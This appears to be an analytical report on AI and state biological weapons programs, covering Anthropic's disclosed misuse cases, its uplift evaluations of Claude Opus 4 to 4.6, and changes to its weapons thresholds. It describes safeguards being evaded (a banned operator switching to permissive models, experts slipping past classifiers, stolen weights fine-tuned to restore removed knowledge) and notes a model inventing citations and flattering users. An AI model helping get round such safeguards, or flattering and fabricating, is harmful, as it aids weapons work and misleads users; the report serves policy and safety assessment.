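None of the four states in the table admits to a current offensive biological program. Their declarations are weak evidence either way, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention only promise to file them, and just over 110 of 186 did so in 2024. The treaty also has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), so neither an accused state nor the United States can call on treaty inspectors to check an accusation.

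The chemical treaty does have inspectors, but they can miss a lot, as Syria shows. In March 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred sites beyond those Syria had declared may have been part of the former government's program, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The new government is helping the OPCW establish the program's full extent. An outsider who relied on Syria's declarations could therefore have greatly underestimated its facilities for years.

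Most of the evidence behind the American findings is secret, and critics usually complain about this. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the 2020 edition offered little evidence while the administration was itself abandoning arms control agreements, though its criticism covered the whole report, much of which is about nuclear treaties. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticized the 2012 edition as too hesitant, because the department called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its biological obligations. By 2025 the department had concluded that Russia had not. New intelligence or the collapse in relations with Russia could explain the change, but readers can't tell from the public text which mattered more.

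American intelligence agencies have also been wrong about Iraq. They missed a uranium project before the 1991 war, and before the 2003 invasion they reported weapons that no longer existed.

The published evidence is better on capability than on intent. For Russia, the State Department cited multimillion-dollar renovations at a military institute that once worked on viral weapons. For North Korea, it listed equipment and skills that a civilian biotechnology industry would also need. It finds it difficult to separate Iran's permitted public health research, drug production and biodefense from prohibited work. It thinks Iran could turn legitimate research into weapons production if Iran's leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

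News coverage often drops these qualifications. The State Department judged that China "probably is capable of" using publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, but the Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using" AI in its research.

### What Anthropic found among its users

Until September 2026, public discussion of AI and state weapons programs relied on assessments like these and on tests of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added evidence from actual use. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five in biology and six involving conventional weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

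The people in the biology cases were working scientists, and most of them had some connection to a state.

| Research | Users and any state link | Model | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Customers of a platform for life scientists; work planned at a military research institute | Not given | Blocked help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research papers |
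| Adapting an animal influenza virus to mammals | One researcher at a credible institution; no state link given | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Viral genes that suppress the immune system | A reseller's customer; state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5 | Did not block it |
| Animal toxins as a basis for new drugs | State-supported research program | Not given | Largely did not block it |
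| Computer redesign of toxins | National public research program | Not given | Largely did not block it |

Anthropic tied none of the five to a weapons program. It said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions. It described the cases as evidence that state actors of concern seek out its models, not of an imminent threat. Some newspapers went further. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

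Claude's help was mostly ordinary. In the influenza case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, and Anthropic judged that it gave limited, mainly clerical uplift in data analysis, study planning and editing. In the third case, the user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. That is a larger contribution, but the laboratory still has to win the grant and do the research.

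None of the biology cases involved the stronger Claude Fable and Mythos models. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked and had not released Mythos to the general public. The company was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but it no longer makes that claim about its current models.

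Anthropic's classifiers stopped requests in only two of the five cases, although Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had voluntarily blocked "five concerning chats". The classifiers let most of the rest through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on other things. Bans did not always last. After Anthropic shut down the platform in the first case, its operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

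In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for connecting from countries it does not serve. It had no comparably clear rule about their science, so the same researchers might have broken no rule if they had worked from a permitted country under their own names.

### Conventional weapons

The six conventional weapons cases fall outside every CBRN threshold, but they show more clearly how a team that already has expertise uses a model. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, the users were developing weapons software for hardware they already had and knew how to use.

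A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Its members gave several copies of the model different roles, with one writing code and another reviewing it. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

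State links were easier to establish here than in biology. Anthropic connected one user, who was building software for suppressing air defenses, to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. It judged that another user was associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer and was preparing a proposal for the navy. But it concluded that a Russian team developing a drone swarm consisted of freelancers, although they claimed state funding.

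A specification for intercepting torpedoes has an obvious purpose and customer, but either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons program could study how a virus evades immunity. Their requests may be worded identically.

### Why a weapons program can look like ordinary research

Biology is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. Researchers who want to weaken a virus for a vaccine need to know which genes make it dangerous, and so does anyone who wants to strengthen it. Anthropic's investigators could see the questions, the drafts and sometimes the name of an institution, but they could not tell from these what a government would do with the results.

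Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argued that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cited ODNI's assessment as evidence that such actors exist. Openly stating a wish to cause harm is therefore more typical of an amateur. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official progress reports. This might indicate a secret program, or the researcher might only have been protecting unpublished results.

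Scientists in a weapons program may not know they are in one. Anthropic pointed to Biopreparat, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher would have nothing to hide from a model, so a test of sincerity would not identify them. Under the State Department's definition, approval by a country's leaders makes research a weapons program, and a bench scientist's conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to contain any trace of that approval. Iran's leaders may not have given it at all.

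### Detecting a state program by its use of a model

Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because suspicious users are so rare among legitimate ones, even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 research groups at state institutions use a model, and five of them work for a weapons program. If the company's review flags 80% of those five and 5% of the others, it will flag four program groups and about 50 civilian ones, so roughly 93% of the flagged groups will be civilian. If the five ask only for help that a vaccine laboratory would also want, the review will flag them no more often than the others, and a flag won't help identify them.

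Outside knowledge can improve those odds, but it can also lead a company and a government to rely partly on each other's suspicions. Anthropic's concern about one of the toxin cases came partly from international compliance assessments of the country involved. If Anthropic passes the case to a government, the government may count it as further support for the same assessments. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised the broader objection that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

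Anthropic proposes to rely less on what users ask and more on who they are, by offering its strongest biological capabilities only to verified users and keeping enough data to notice misuse. This should work well against resellers and people with false identities, but less well against a state, which can use a real institute that has real scientists and a genuine medical project. The Soviet Union and South Africa both ran weapons work through organizations that passed as civilian companies.

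A developer also sees only part of a program's use of AI. The user working on air defense software ran a second model on an internal network, where no outside company could observe it, and a state that stole a model's weights could run that model the same way. Anthropic is most likely to catch programs that depend on its servers and hide their activity badly. Finding no weapons program in its records is therefore weak evidence that none is using AI.

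The records are more useful for showing what expert users want from a model. They wanted software, grant applications, data analysis, editing and criticism of their drafts. Several of these tasks fall outside the users' specialties, and the users could have done the rest themselves, more slowly. A test that measures only whether a model can outdo specialists at biology would miss much of this help, which could still count as the "acceleration of existing processes" that CBRN-4 covered.

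## Testing Claude Opus 4 to 4.6 for uplift to a state program

Anthropic released four Claude Opus models between May 2025 and February 2026, and each time it concluded that the model had not reached CBRN-4, its threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programs. The company had no state program to test, so it gave biologists written tasks to do with and without Claude, asked specialists to question the models, and gave the models problems to solve alone. It published the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany each model.

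Most of these tests were "rule-out" evaluations. Anthropic chooses a level of performance that it would expect a dangerous model to reach, so a model that falls short is probably not dangerous. Reaching the level proves much less, because a model that isn't dangerous may reach it too. When a model does reach it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to judge the model on other evidence.

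CBRN-4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran its own tests only in biology. For Opus 4, it also used analysis of chemical risks by the British and American AI safety institutes. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons tests the models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic doesn't publish those results, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of these models would help a nuclear program.

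To estimate the most the models could do, Anthropic mainly used "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Scores in the table are shares of the maximum, and a critical failure is an error that would make a participant's plan fail.

| Test | Comparison | Level that would rule CBRN-4 out | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol trial | PhD biologists with only the internet | At first, 4.5 or more critical failures out of 18 and no more than twice the control group's score; for Opus 4.6, 1.8 or more failures | 8.4 failures; 1.82 times the control score | 5.8 failures, later given as 5.6; 1.97 times the control score | 6.6 failures |
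| Creative biology trial | PhD molecular biologists with only the internet | No significant gain, or no participant who fully succeeds | No trial | About twice the control score | About twice the control score |
| Expert red-teaming | Earlier models | No fixed level | One expert: little uplift | One expert: some credible ideas | Over a dozen experts: faster research, few new ideas |
| Computational biology | Bounds set with outside specialists | Scores below the lower bound | Below it on 4 of 6 tasks | Below it on 3 of 6 | Below it on none |
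| Creative biology questions | PhD biologists, who scored 0.14 on some of the questions | None | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

### The virology protocol trial

In this trial, people with PhDs in biology wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Some had Claude and the internet, while a control group had only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 possible critical failures.

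The groups were small. Ten people used Opus 4.5, with a control group of eleven, according to details Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Ten people used Opus 4.6, with a control group of six. Each participant had 16 hours, spread over several days. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call the participants "experts", but none had a background in biological weapons or defense.

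The published case for releasing Opus 4 did not include this trial. The only trial with human participants in that case concerned the lower threshold, CBRN-3. Anthropic published the Opus 4 result later, with the result for Opus 4.5. The company had registered two warning signs in advance: an average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 1.97 times the control group's score, just below the first warning level, and 5.8 critical failures.

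For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the warning threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8. It said the new threshold better represented the obstacles people meet when turning a complex protocol into physical work. It no longer mentioned the comparison with twice the control score.

There is a reasonable case for the lower number, since one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. If the 18 checks were independent and equally hard, a group averaging 4.5 failures would produce a flawless protocol about once in 180 attempts, and a group averaging 1.8 would do so about once in seven. But a rule-out test is supposed to give early warning, and the new level gives less warning. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, which would have stayed below the threshold under either number, but it did for Mythos Preview, whose users averaged 4.3 failures.

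The system card for Opus 4.6 gives an average of 6.6 critical failures, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives 5.6. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Anthropic printed it in two editions of the system card and repeated it in the card for Mythos Preview, which lists 5.6 as the result for Opus 4.5. The *Risk Report* probably gives the older model's result by mistake.

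Both figures are far above 1.8, so the error does not affect the conclusion about the threshold. But it hides that people using the newer model did worse, scoring 0.52 on average compared with 0.61 for those using Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 result had also changed from the one in that model's own card, which reported an average score of 0.67 and 5.8 failures. In its account of the trial, Anthropic gave no reason for the change.

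Anthropic suggested that differences in time might explain some of the results, because the Opus 4 groups had two days, the Opus 4.5 groups four and the Opus 4.6 groups three. Dividing the published scores by the published uplift multiples gives control-group scores of about 0.27 in the two-day trial and 0.34 in the four-day trial. Unaided biologists therefore seem to score about a quarter higher with twice the time, though the groups were so small that chance could account for some of the difference. Because an extra day may affect scores as much as a new model does, these trials can detect large jumps in ability but not small ones.

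### The creative biology trial

The virology trial tested whether people could reproduce something already known. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a trial to test whether Claude could raise people with strong backgrounds in molecular biology to the level of world-class experts, which is close to Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some used Claude, and the others had only the internet. Several outside experts, including former government staff, graded the reports.

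Anthropic had said in advance that it would treat the result as a warning only if the group with Claude did significantly better than the control group and some of its members fully succeeded. The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. The graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic concluded that the model sped up research without providing a creative leap beyond what experts already know.

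The requirement that someone fully succeed is hard to meet in a small trial. If Claude enabled one user in twenty to succeed, a group of ten would have no successes 60% of the time. A program that gave the model to a hundred scientists could expect about five successes.

According to the *Risk Report*, some of the expert graders found some of the plans concerning, but no plan concerned all of them. Wide agreement is a demanding standard for novel ideas, because experts often disagree about whether an untested idea will work. Anthropic could only have settled such a disagreement by running the experiment, and it could not run a dangerous one.

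### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming means asking outsiders to probe a model for dangerous behavior. For CBRN-4, specialists talked with Claude about designing biological weapons and then reported whether it would help experts develop novel threats. The exercise had no control group or score, so the specialists mainly compared Claude with their own knowledge and with earlier models.

One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity tested Opus 4 over two days. Anthropic reported that the model gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A single expert tested Opus 4.5, also over two days. Unlike previous models, it produced some creative ideas for enhanced biological threats that the expert considered credible, and it made fewer critical errors. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign".

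Anthropic brought in more than a dozen specialists to test Opus 4.6, including virologists and immunologists. They generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader, because it could summarize papers and generate many ideas quickly. It did not consistently produce insights beyond the published literature. Anthropic also reported that the model invented citations, flattered its users, was overconfident and struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones.

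A panel's judgment is better evidence than one person's, but the change makes the results hard to compare. The expert who was impressed by Opus 4.5 might have been easier to impress than the panel. The *Risk Report* also leaves it unclear how many experts tested Opus 4.6, because it describes the exercise as two days with one expert and then summarizes what several "red-teamers" agreed on.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, also tested Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for a week each. In the system cards, Anthropic described the purpose of these tests but not the findings.

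### Computational and creative biology questions

The remaining tests had no human participants. Faculty.ai, a British AI company, helped Anthropic develop six tasks in which a model had to analyze and design biological material on a computer, using specialized software and large databases. Outside specialists helped set two bounds for each task. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a score below the lower bound means the model clearly cannot do the task, and a score above the upper bound means it succeeds.

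Opus 4 scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks. Some of its better scores may have been too high, because Anthropic found that models could sometimes look up an answer or recall it from training instead of working it out. Opus 4.5 scored below the lower bound on three tasks. Opus 4.6 scored above the lower bound on all six and above the upper bound on three, so the test could no longer rule out CBRN-4.

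Two further tests measured how much Claude could help with biological research in general, not only weapons work. Opus 4.5 scored 0.73 on a set of data-processing problems on which specialists with PhDs scored 0.62. Opus 4.6 scored 0.615 on a harder set, narrowly above a human baseline of 0.573. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to speed up experts at basic biology was unlikely to reach CBRN-4, but by early 2026 that argument no longer applied.

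The creative biology questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. They are about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, so a developer can publish the results without revealing anything dangerous. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, SecureBio had no human results but expected experts to score about 10%. Biologists with PhDs later scored 14% on some of the questions. Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

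Anthropic considered the test only a weak signal despite the gap between 14% and 60%, for two reasons. Nobody knows what score would correspond to real help with a weapon. Gradual improvement can also make it hard to notice when a model becomes dangerous, which the company compared to boiling a frog. Scores rose from 0.45 for Opus 4 to 0.48 for Opus 4.1, 0.52 for Opus 4.5 and 0.60 for Opus 4.6. The margin of error for Opus 4 was 0.08, so no single increase was larger than that margin, but the total increase was nearly twice as large.

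Using average scores also suits a novice better than a state. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an adversary "would not be able to verify which answers were correct". That is a fair assumption about someone without a laboratory. A state program with a laboratory could test several answers and keep the one that worked, so the true figure for a state lies between 0.45 and 0.81.

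Anthropic dropped both the creative questions and the six computational tasks when it tested Mythos Preview, partly because of concerns about how it had specified and scored the tasks. It added that these tests had played only "a very limited role" in earlier assessments, which is hard to reconcile with the system cards. The dropped tests were two of the three CBRN-4 tests in the Opus 4 card. For Opus 4.1, a small upgrade, Anthropic ran only automated tests and used just these two to rule out CBRN-4.

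### How the conclusion became less certain

Anthropic judged both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 to be "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. For Opus 4.6, it wrote only that current models were "short of" the threshold, that the margin for ruling it out was narrowing, and that it expected later models to be harder to assess. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out the threshold, so the conclusion relied on the two trials and the red-teaming. The *Risk Report* rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

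The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on for the next generation. The evidence supports both parts of that view. Opus 4.6's results in the virology trial were below every level Anthropic had set. But one group of tests had stopped being useful, and much of the remaining evidence depended on a few experts' opinions.

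### Laboratories, colleagues and years of time

The virology trial treated every critical failure as fatal because the participants had one attempt, on paper. A program with a laboratory can test a protocol and correct it when it fails, so an error may delay the project without ending it. If each error took six weeks to find and fix, a model that reduced the errors in a plan from nine to six would cut the correction time from 54 weeks to 36, even though both plans would be far too flawed to trigger a warning in Anthropic's trial.

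Working in a team would also change the result. A participant who averages 6.6 failures on 18 checks fails each check about 37% of the time. If three such people worked separately and then compared notes, all three would fail a given check only about 5% of the time, and their combined protocol would average 0.9 failures, well below 1.8. Real teams would do worse, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult steps, especially if they all consult the same model. They might also fail to recognize which answer is right. Teams without Claude would benefit from comparing notes too, so a fair test would compare teams with the model to teams without it, whereas Anthropic compared individuals.

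A program can also start from its best draft, an advantage that averages don't show. Anthropic reports that the best protocol written with Opus 4.6 had two critical failures, compared with the group's average of 6.6.

However, the trials may overstate how much Claude adds to a program's knowledge. Their control groups had only the internet, and a model that doubles the score of a biologist who has never done this kind of work may add nothing to what a veteran knows. The trials cannot show whether this error is larger than the errors that understate Claude's effect.

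The trials also measured the wrong quantity for one of the three kinds of help in the CBRN-4 definition, the acceleration of existing processes. Participants had a fixed time, and graders compared the quality of their work. To measure acceleration, Anthropic would have had to compare how long people took to reach a fixed quality. A team with years available might eventually write as good a protocol without Claude as with it, and the entire benefit of using Claude would be the time saved.

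### Other ways to measure help to an existing program

The simplest way to estimate time saved is to ask experts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its red-teamers to rate uplift from 0 to 4. Level 1 means the model is comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, and level 2 means it saves an expert "meaningful time". Level 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and level 4 is like getting insights from a world-leading expert. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, chose level 4, Anthropic would treat that as a meaningful sign of ability with novel weapons.

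This scale is more useful than an error count for assessing uplift to a state program, because it compares the model with people the program might otherwise recruit. But "meaningful time" could be a week or a year, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Opus 4.6, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

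A stricter measure would be the pace of the whole project. Anthropic has proposed this measure for its own AI research, with a threshold of roughly two years of progress in one year. Anthropic counts only the acceleration that AI causes, since new staff or equipment can also speed up a project. It also warns that doubling each person's output does not double the pace of progress. It first checks whether overall progress has accelerated, because otherwise there is no acceleration to attribute to AI.

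The gap between how much a model speeds up individuals and how much it speeds up the whole project is especially large for weapons programs. If reading, planning and writing take 30% of a program's time, a model that halves the time they take shortens the project by 15%. Even a model that did them instantly would shorten it by only 30%, because construction, production and testing would take as long as before. South Africa's Roodeplaat laboratory took about three years to become fully operational, and advice from a model would probably have saved little of that time.

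Measuring the pace of a foreign program that hides its work would be much harder than measuring the pace of Anthropic's own research, which the company can observe directly. Yet its evidence about its own research has been criticized. The *Risk Report* argued that the risk from models automating research in any field was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this.

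Another approach is to count the specialists a model could replace. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since rewritten its threshold for novel weapons to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. One of Anthropic's tests compares Claude with people in the job market. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had asked 57 people with strong backgrounds in AI and biology to predict how well RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. Anthropic gave its models the same task and set one warning level at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score. Because the data are unpublished, a model cannot find the answers in the literature, which had been a problem with the earlier computational tasks.

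MCNAIR objected that the comparison may understate what the models can do. People had two to three hours, while models had a two-hour limit and a budget of a million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Those tokens cost about $50 at list prices, and MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the models' resources. A state would have no reason to limit its spending to $50. The test also covers only one specialty, so it is weak evidence about a program that is short of some other kind of expert.

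Anthropic's system cards from this period do not report how many failed experiments a model helps avoid, a measure that would come closer to a program's actual work. To test this, a developer could collect harmless experiments with unpublished results, ask scientists with and without the model to choose which to run, and count how many of their choices fail. If the model raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, a laboratory would need about seven attempts per success instead of ten. The red-teamers complained that Opus 4.6 could not reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, which suggests that it would not have done very well on this test.

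The other is a comparison with the timeline of a past program. Historians and former weapons scientists could list the delays in a program such as Iraq's and judge which ones a model could have shortened. This would keep the evaluator from blaming every delay on a lack of information, since secrecy and bad management also caused many. But the records are incomplete, and accounts of Iraq's biological program disagree about when it began, so shortening the program by two years could look decisive or modest depending on the start date the evaluator chose.

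### Limits that Anthropic admits

Anthropic says it doesn't know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. It is also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed agreed that tacit knowledge is important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic has also warned that the ability to write a protocol may correlate poorly with the ability to carry it out, and it has funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

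A more basic limit is that Anthropic had not yet developed detailed threat models identifying the kinds of AI help most likely to matter for novel weapons, as it wrote in the *Risk Report* nearly a year after CBRN-4 took effect. Its tests gave only "general indications of potential risk". Without such threat models, a developer cannot tell whether a high score on computational tasks is more worrying than a high score on protocols, or which weaknesses would hold a program back.

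Anthropic also had little else to rely on if its judgment was wrong. Its classifiers targeted known weapons, and the only current protection it listed against novel ones was continued monitoring of what its models could do. Extending the classifiers would have blocked useful research, and Anthropic said it was not clear that the benefits to society would outweigh the drawbacks.

For states, Anthropic's most important admission is that removing some material from Claude's training data to make the model less dangerous had somewhat reduced the scores in the *Risk Report*. Anthropic thought a sophisticated actor with the model weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material. The helpful-only versions used in the tests do not solve this problem, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned.

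A state that stole Opus 4.6 might therefore have had a more capable model than the one Anthropic tested. The ASL-3 security standard left most state attackers out of its scope on the understanding that tests would show the model was of little use to them, but Anthropic had tested it without the missing data. A state program could also add its own unpublished records, which no outside developer could include in a test.

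It is unclear how much this would have changed the results. Restoring the missing material would probably have helped most with factual gaps, such as those that cause critical failures in a protocol. It would have helped less with the poor judgment that the red-teamers described, because more documents on a subject do not necessarily teach a model which new ideas are worth trying.

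## How Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the CBRN-4 threshold, and later that month it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, has a different upper threshold, which covers only novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not change that threshold in two April updates but reworded it on May 26, in version 3.3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the May wording and is the latest confirmed version.

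| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026), unchanged in 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | State programs; in the working definition, a team of biologists | "Threat actors", for example expert-backed teams | A "well-resourced team" |
| Money | "Moderately resourced" | "Moderately resourced" | For example, millions of dollars |
| Staff | Relevant expert teams; in the working definition, entry-level PhD biologists | Experts, not described further | For example, support from recent PhDs from top international programs |
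| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Novel chemical and biological | Novel chemical and biological |
| Help that counts | Substantial uplift to development | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Standing in for one of, for example, hundreds of world-leading specialists |
| Baseline | None | None | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Severity | No minimum | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
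| Anthropic's own safeguards | ASL-4, never described | At least ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses | The same |
| Recommendation to the industry | None | Security roughly at RAND SL4 | The same |

### What Anthropic dropped in February

The most visible change was that Anthropic removed the word "state". It kept "moderately resourced" from CBRN-4, still without defining it, but now applied the phrase to teams that could belong to a government, a company or a sect. The new wording would therefore cover Aum Shinrikyo's chemists, whom the 2025 wording would have left out.

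Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold in version 3.0, which its changelog describes only as a comprehensive rewrite. There is a reasonable case for removing them, since the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which a language model cannot supply, and a radiological weapon could hardly do as much damage as a pandemic. But better technical advice might have saved Iraq some of the billions it spent on enriching uranium, and help of that kind no longer counts toward the threshold.

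Anthropic also limited the upper threshold to novel weapons, whereas CBRN-4 had also covered known ones. The lower threshold covers known weapons, but only when a model helps people with basic technical backgrounds. A model whose only effect was to help a state program make a known agent would therefore cross neither threshold. This is a large omission, since even the Soviet stockpile consisted of known agents. The classifiers make the omission matter less in practice, unless a state steals the weights.

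Between February and May, the severity requirement left another gap. A weapon counted only if it could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, which killed millions of people, so helping an expert team design a new pathogen about as deadly as COVID-19 would have crossed neither threshold. Anthropic closed this gap in May by lowering the bar to consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold nominally includes chemical weapons, but even the lower bar is probably too high for any of them, because chemicals do not spread from person to person.

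### The secret programs Anthropic still had in mind

Anthropic still considered state weapons programs in 2026. In its February Risk Report, it wrote that it was focused on novel weapons from "moderately well-resourced programs". It noted that treaties prohibit such programs and cited nine pages of the U.S. State Department's compliance report as credible evidence that some operate in secret. In August, Anthropic again pointed to state programs when explaining the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model.

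The Risk Report gives Anthropic's fullest account of how the danger might arise. A capable enough model would contribute to a major weapons project somewhat like a team of world-class experts, by suggesting hypotheses and helping to develop and improve designs. A catastrophe would then require three unlikely events: a well-resourced attempt to build the weapon in violation of the treaties, success in developing it, and its deliberate or accidental release. Anthropic considered each event plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

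Invented figures can illustrate why Anthropic still made this a priority. If an attempt to build a weapon has a 20% chance of happening and a 20% chance of succeeding, and a finished weapon has a 5% chance of being released, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2%. A model that doubles the chance of success raises it to 0.4%. If the weapon would kill 10 million people, the model has added 20,000 expected deaths, although the catastrophe remains very unlikely. Anthropic also argued that defenses against such weapons are hard to build, unlike defenses against cyberattacks, and that rare catastrophes give little warning to learn from.

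Anthropic expected novel weapons to attract more sophisticated actors than known weapons, at least for now. It planned to consider smaller groups and individuals once AI was capable enough to make the threat from programs plausible. So for novel weapons, it expected programs, which can test a new design, to benefit before individuals, although novices benefit first across its two tiers as a whole.

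The Risk Report is much less clear about resources. Its chapter on novel weapons defines the threat in terms of "moderately resourced" actors but explains it in terms of "moderately well-resourced" programs. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not help "already well-resourced" or "already-sufficiently-resourced" programs. These phrases might all describe the same actor, but a model that cannot help a well-resourced program might still help a moderately resourced one that has more gaps to fill.

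### One specialist out of a few hundred

In May, Anthropic chose the term "well-resourced" and explained it in a footnote, giving the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. It added that it was focused on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

Anthropic also changed the required capability, so the threshold now covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team using such a system could take a new weapon from design to use, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Another footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number.

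The 2023 baseline is a clear improvement on CBRN-4, which had no baseline. Evaluators now know to compare the team's prospects with what they would be if only the AI models of 2023 existed. The fixed date avoids risk creep and keeps Anthropic's model from looking harmless just because a competitor has released an equally strong one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days after the change, Anthropic said that it already measured uplift this way.

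The change from "help" to "substitute" had a larger effect. Under CBRN-4 and version 3.0, an evaluator had to estimate how much a model helped. Since May, the evaluator has had to judge whether the model would let a team do something it could otherwise have done only by recruiting a leading specialist. A program that would finish a weapon in eight years without the model and four with it does not meet this test, because it would have succeeded anyway. CBRN-4 had listed accelerating existing processes as an example of dangerous help.

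The same condition excludes many state programs. A government that already employs a leading specialist, or can order one to join, does not need a model to fill that role. The wording is a much better fit for a smaller state that has competent biologists but no leading specialist and cannot recruit one from abroad.

Anthropic's separate threshold for automated research still covers AI that could dramatically accelerate large, top-tier teams of researchers in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. In principle, this includes a state's nuclear program. But the company currently evaluates the threshold only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess, so this evaluation does not test how much a model would speed up a weapons program.

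The May text resembles Anthropic's old working definition of CBRN-4. Both compare people early in their careers with the best in the world. In 2025 the model had to make up the difference between two teams, while under the May text it has to replace one person. By that comparison, the threshold became easier to cross.

### What "millions of dollars" buys

Anthropic changed the actor's label from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced", but the budget that goes with it is only "millions", which taken literally means less than about $10 million. South Africa's Roodeplaat laboratory, the smallest of the state efforts with published accounts, cost about $12 million to $16 million a year in today's money. A team with $5 million could have kept it running for four or five months.

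| | Cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team | Millions |
| 1993 estimate for a biological arsenal, without research | Under $23 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program | About $69 million |
| Roodeplaat, in total | $110 million to $140 million |
| Project Coast as a whole | $450 million to $600 million |
| First 15 years of the Soviet Union's Biopreparat | About $8 billion |

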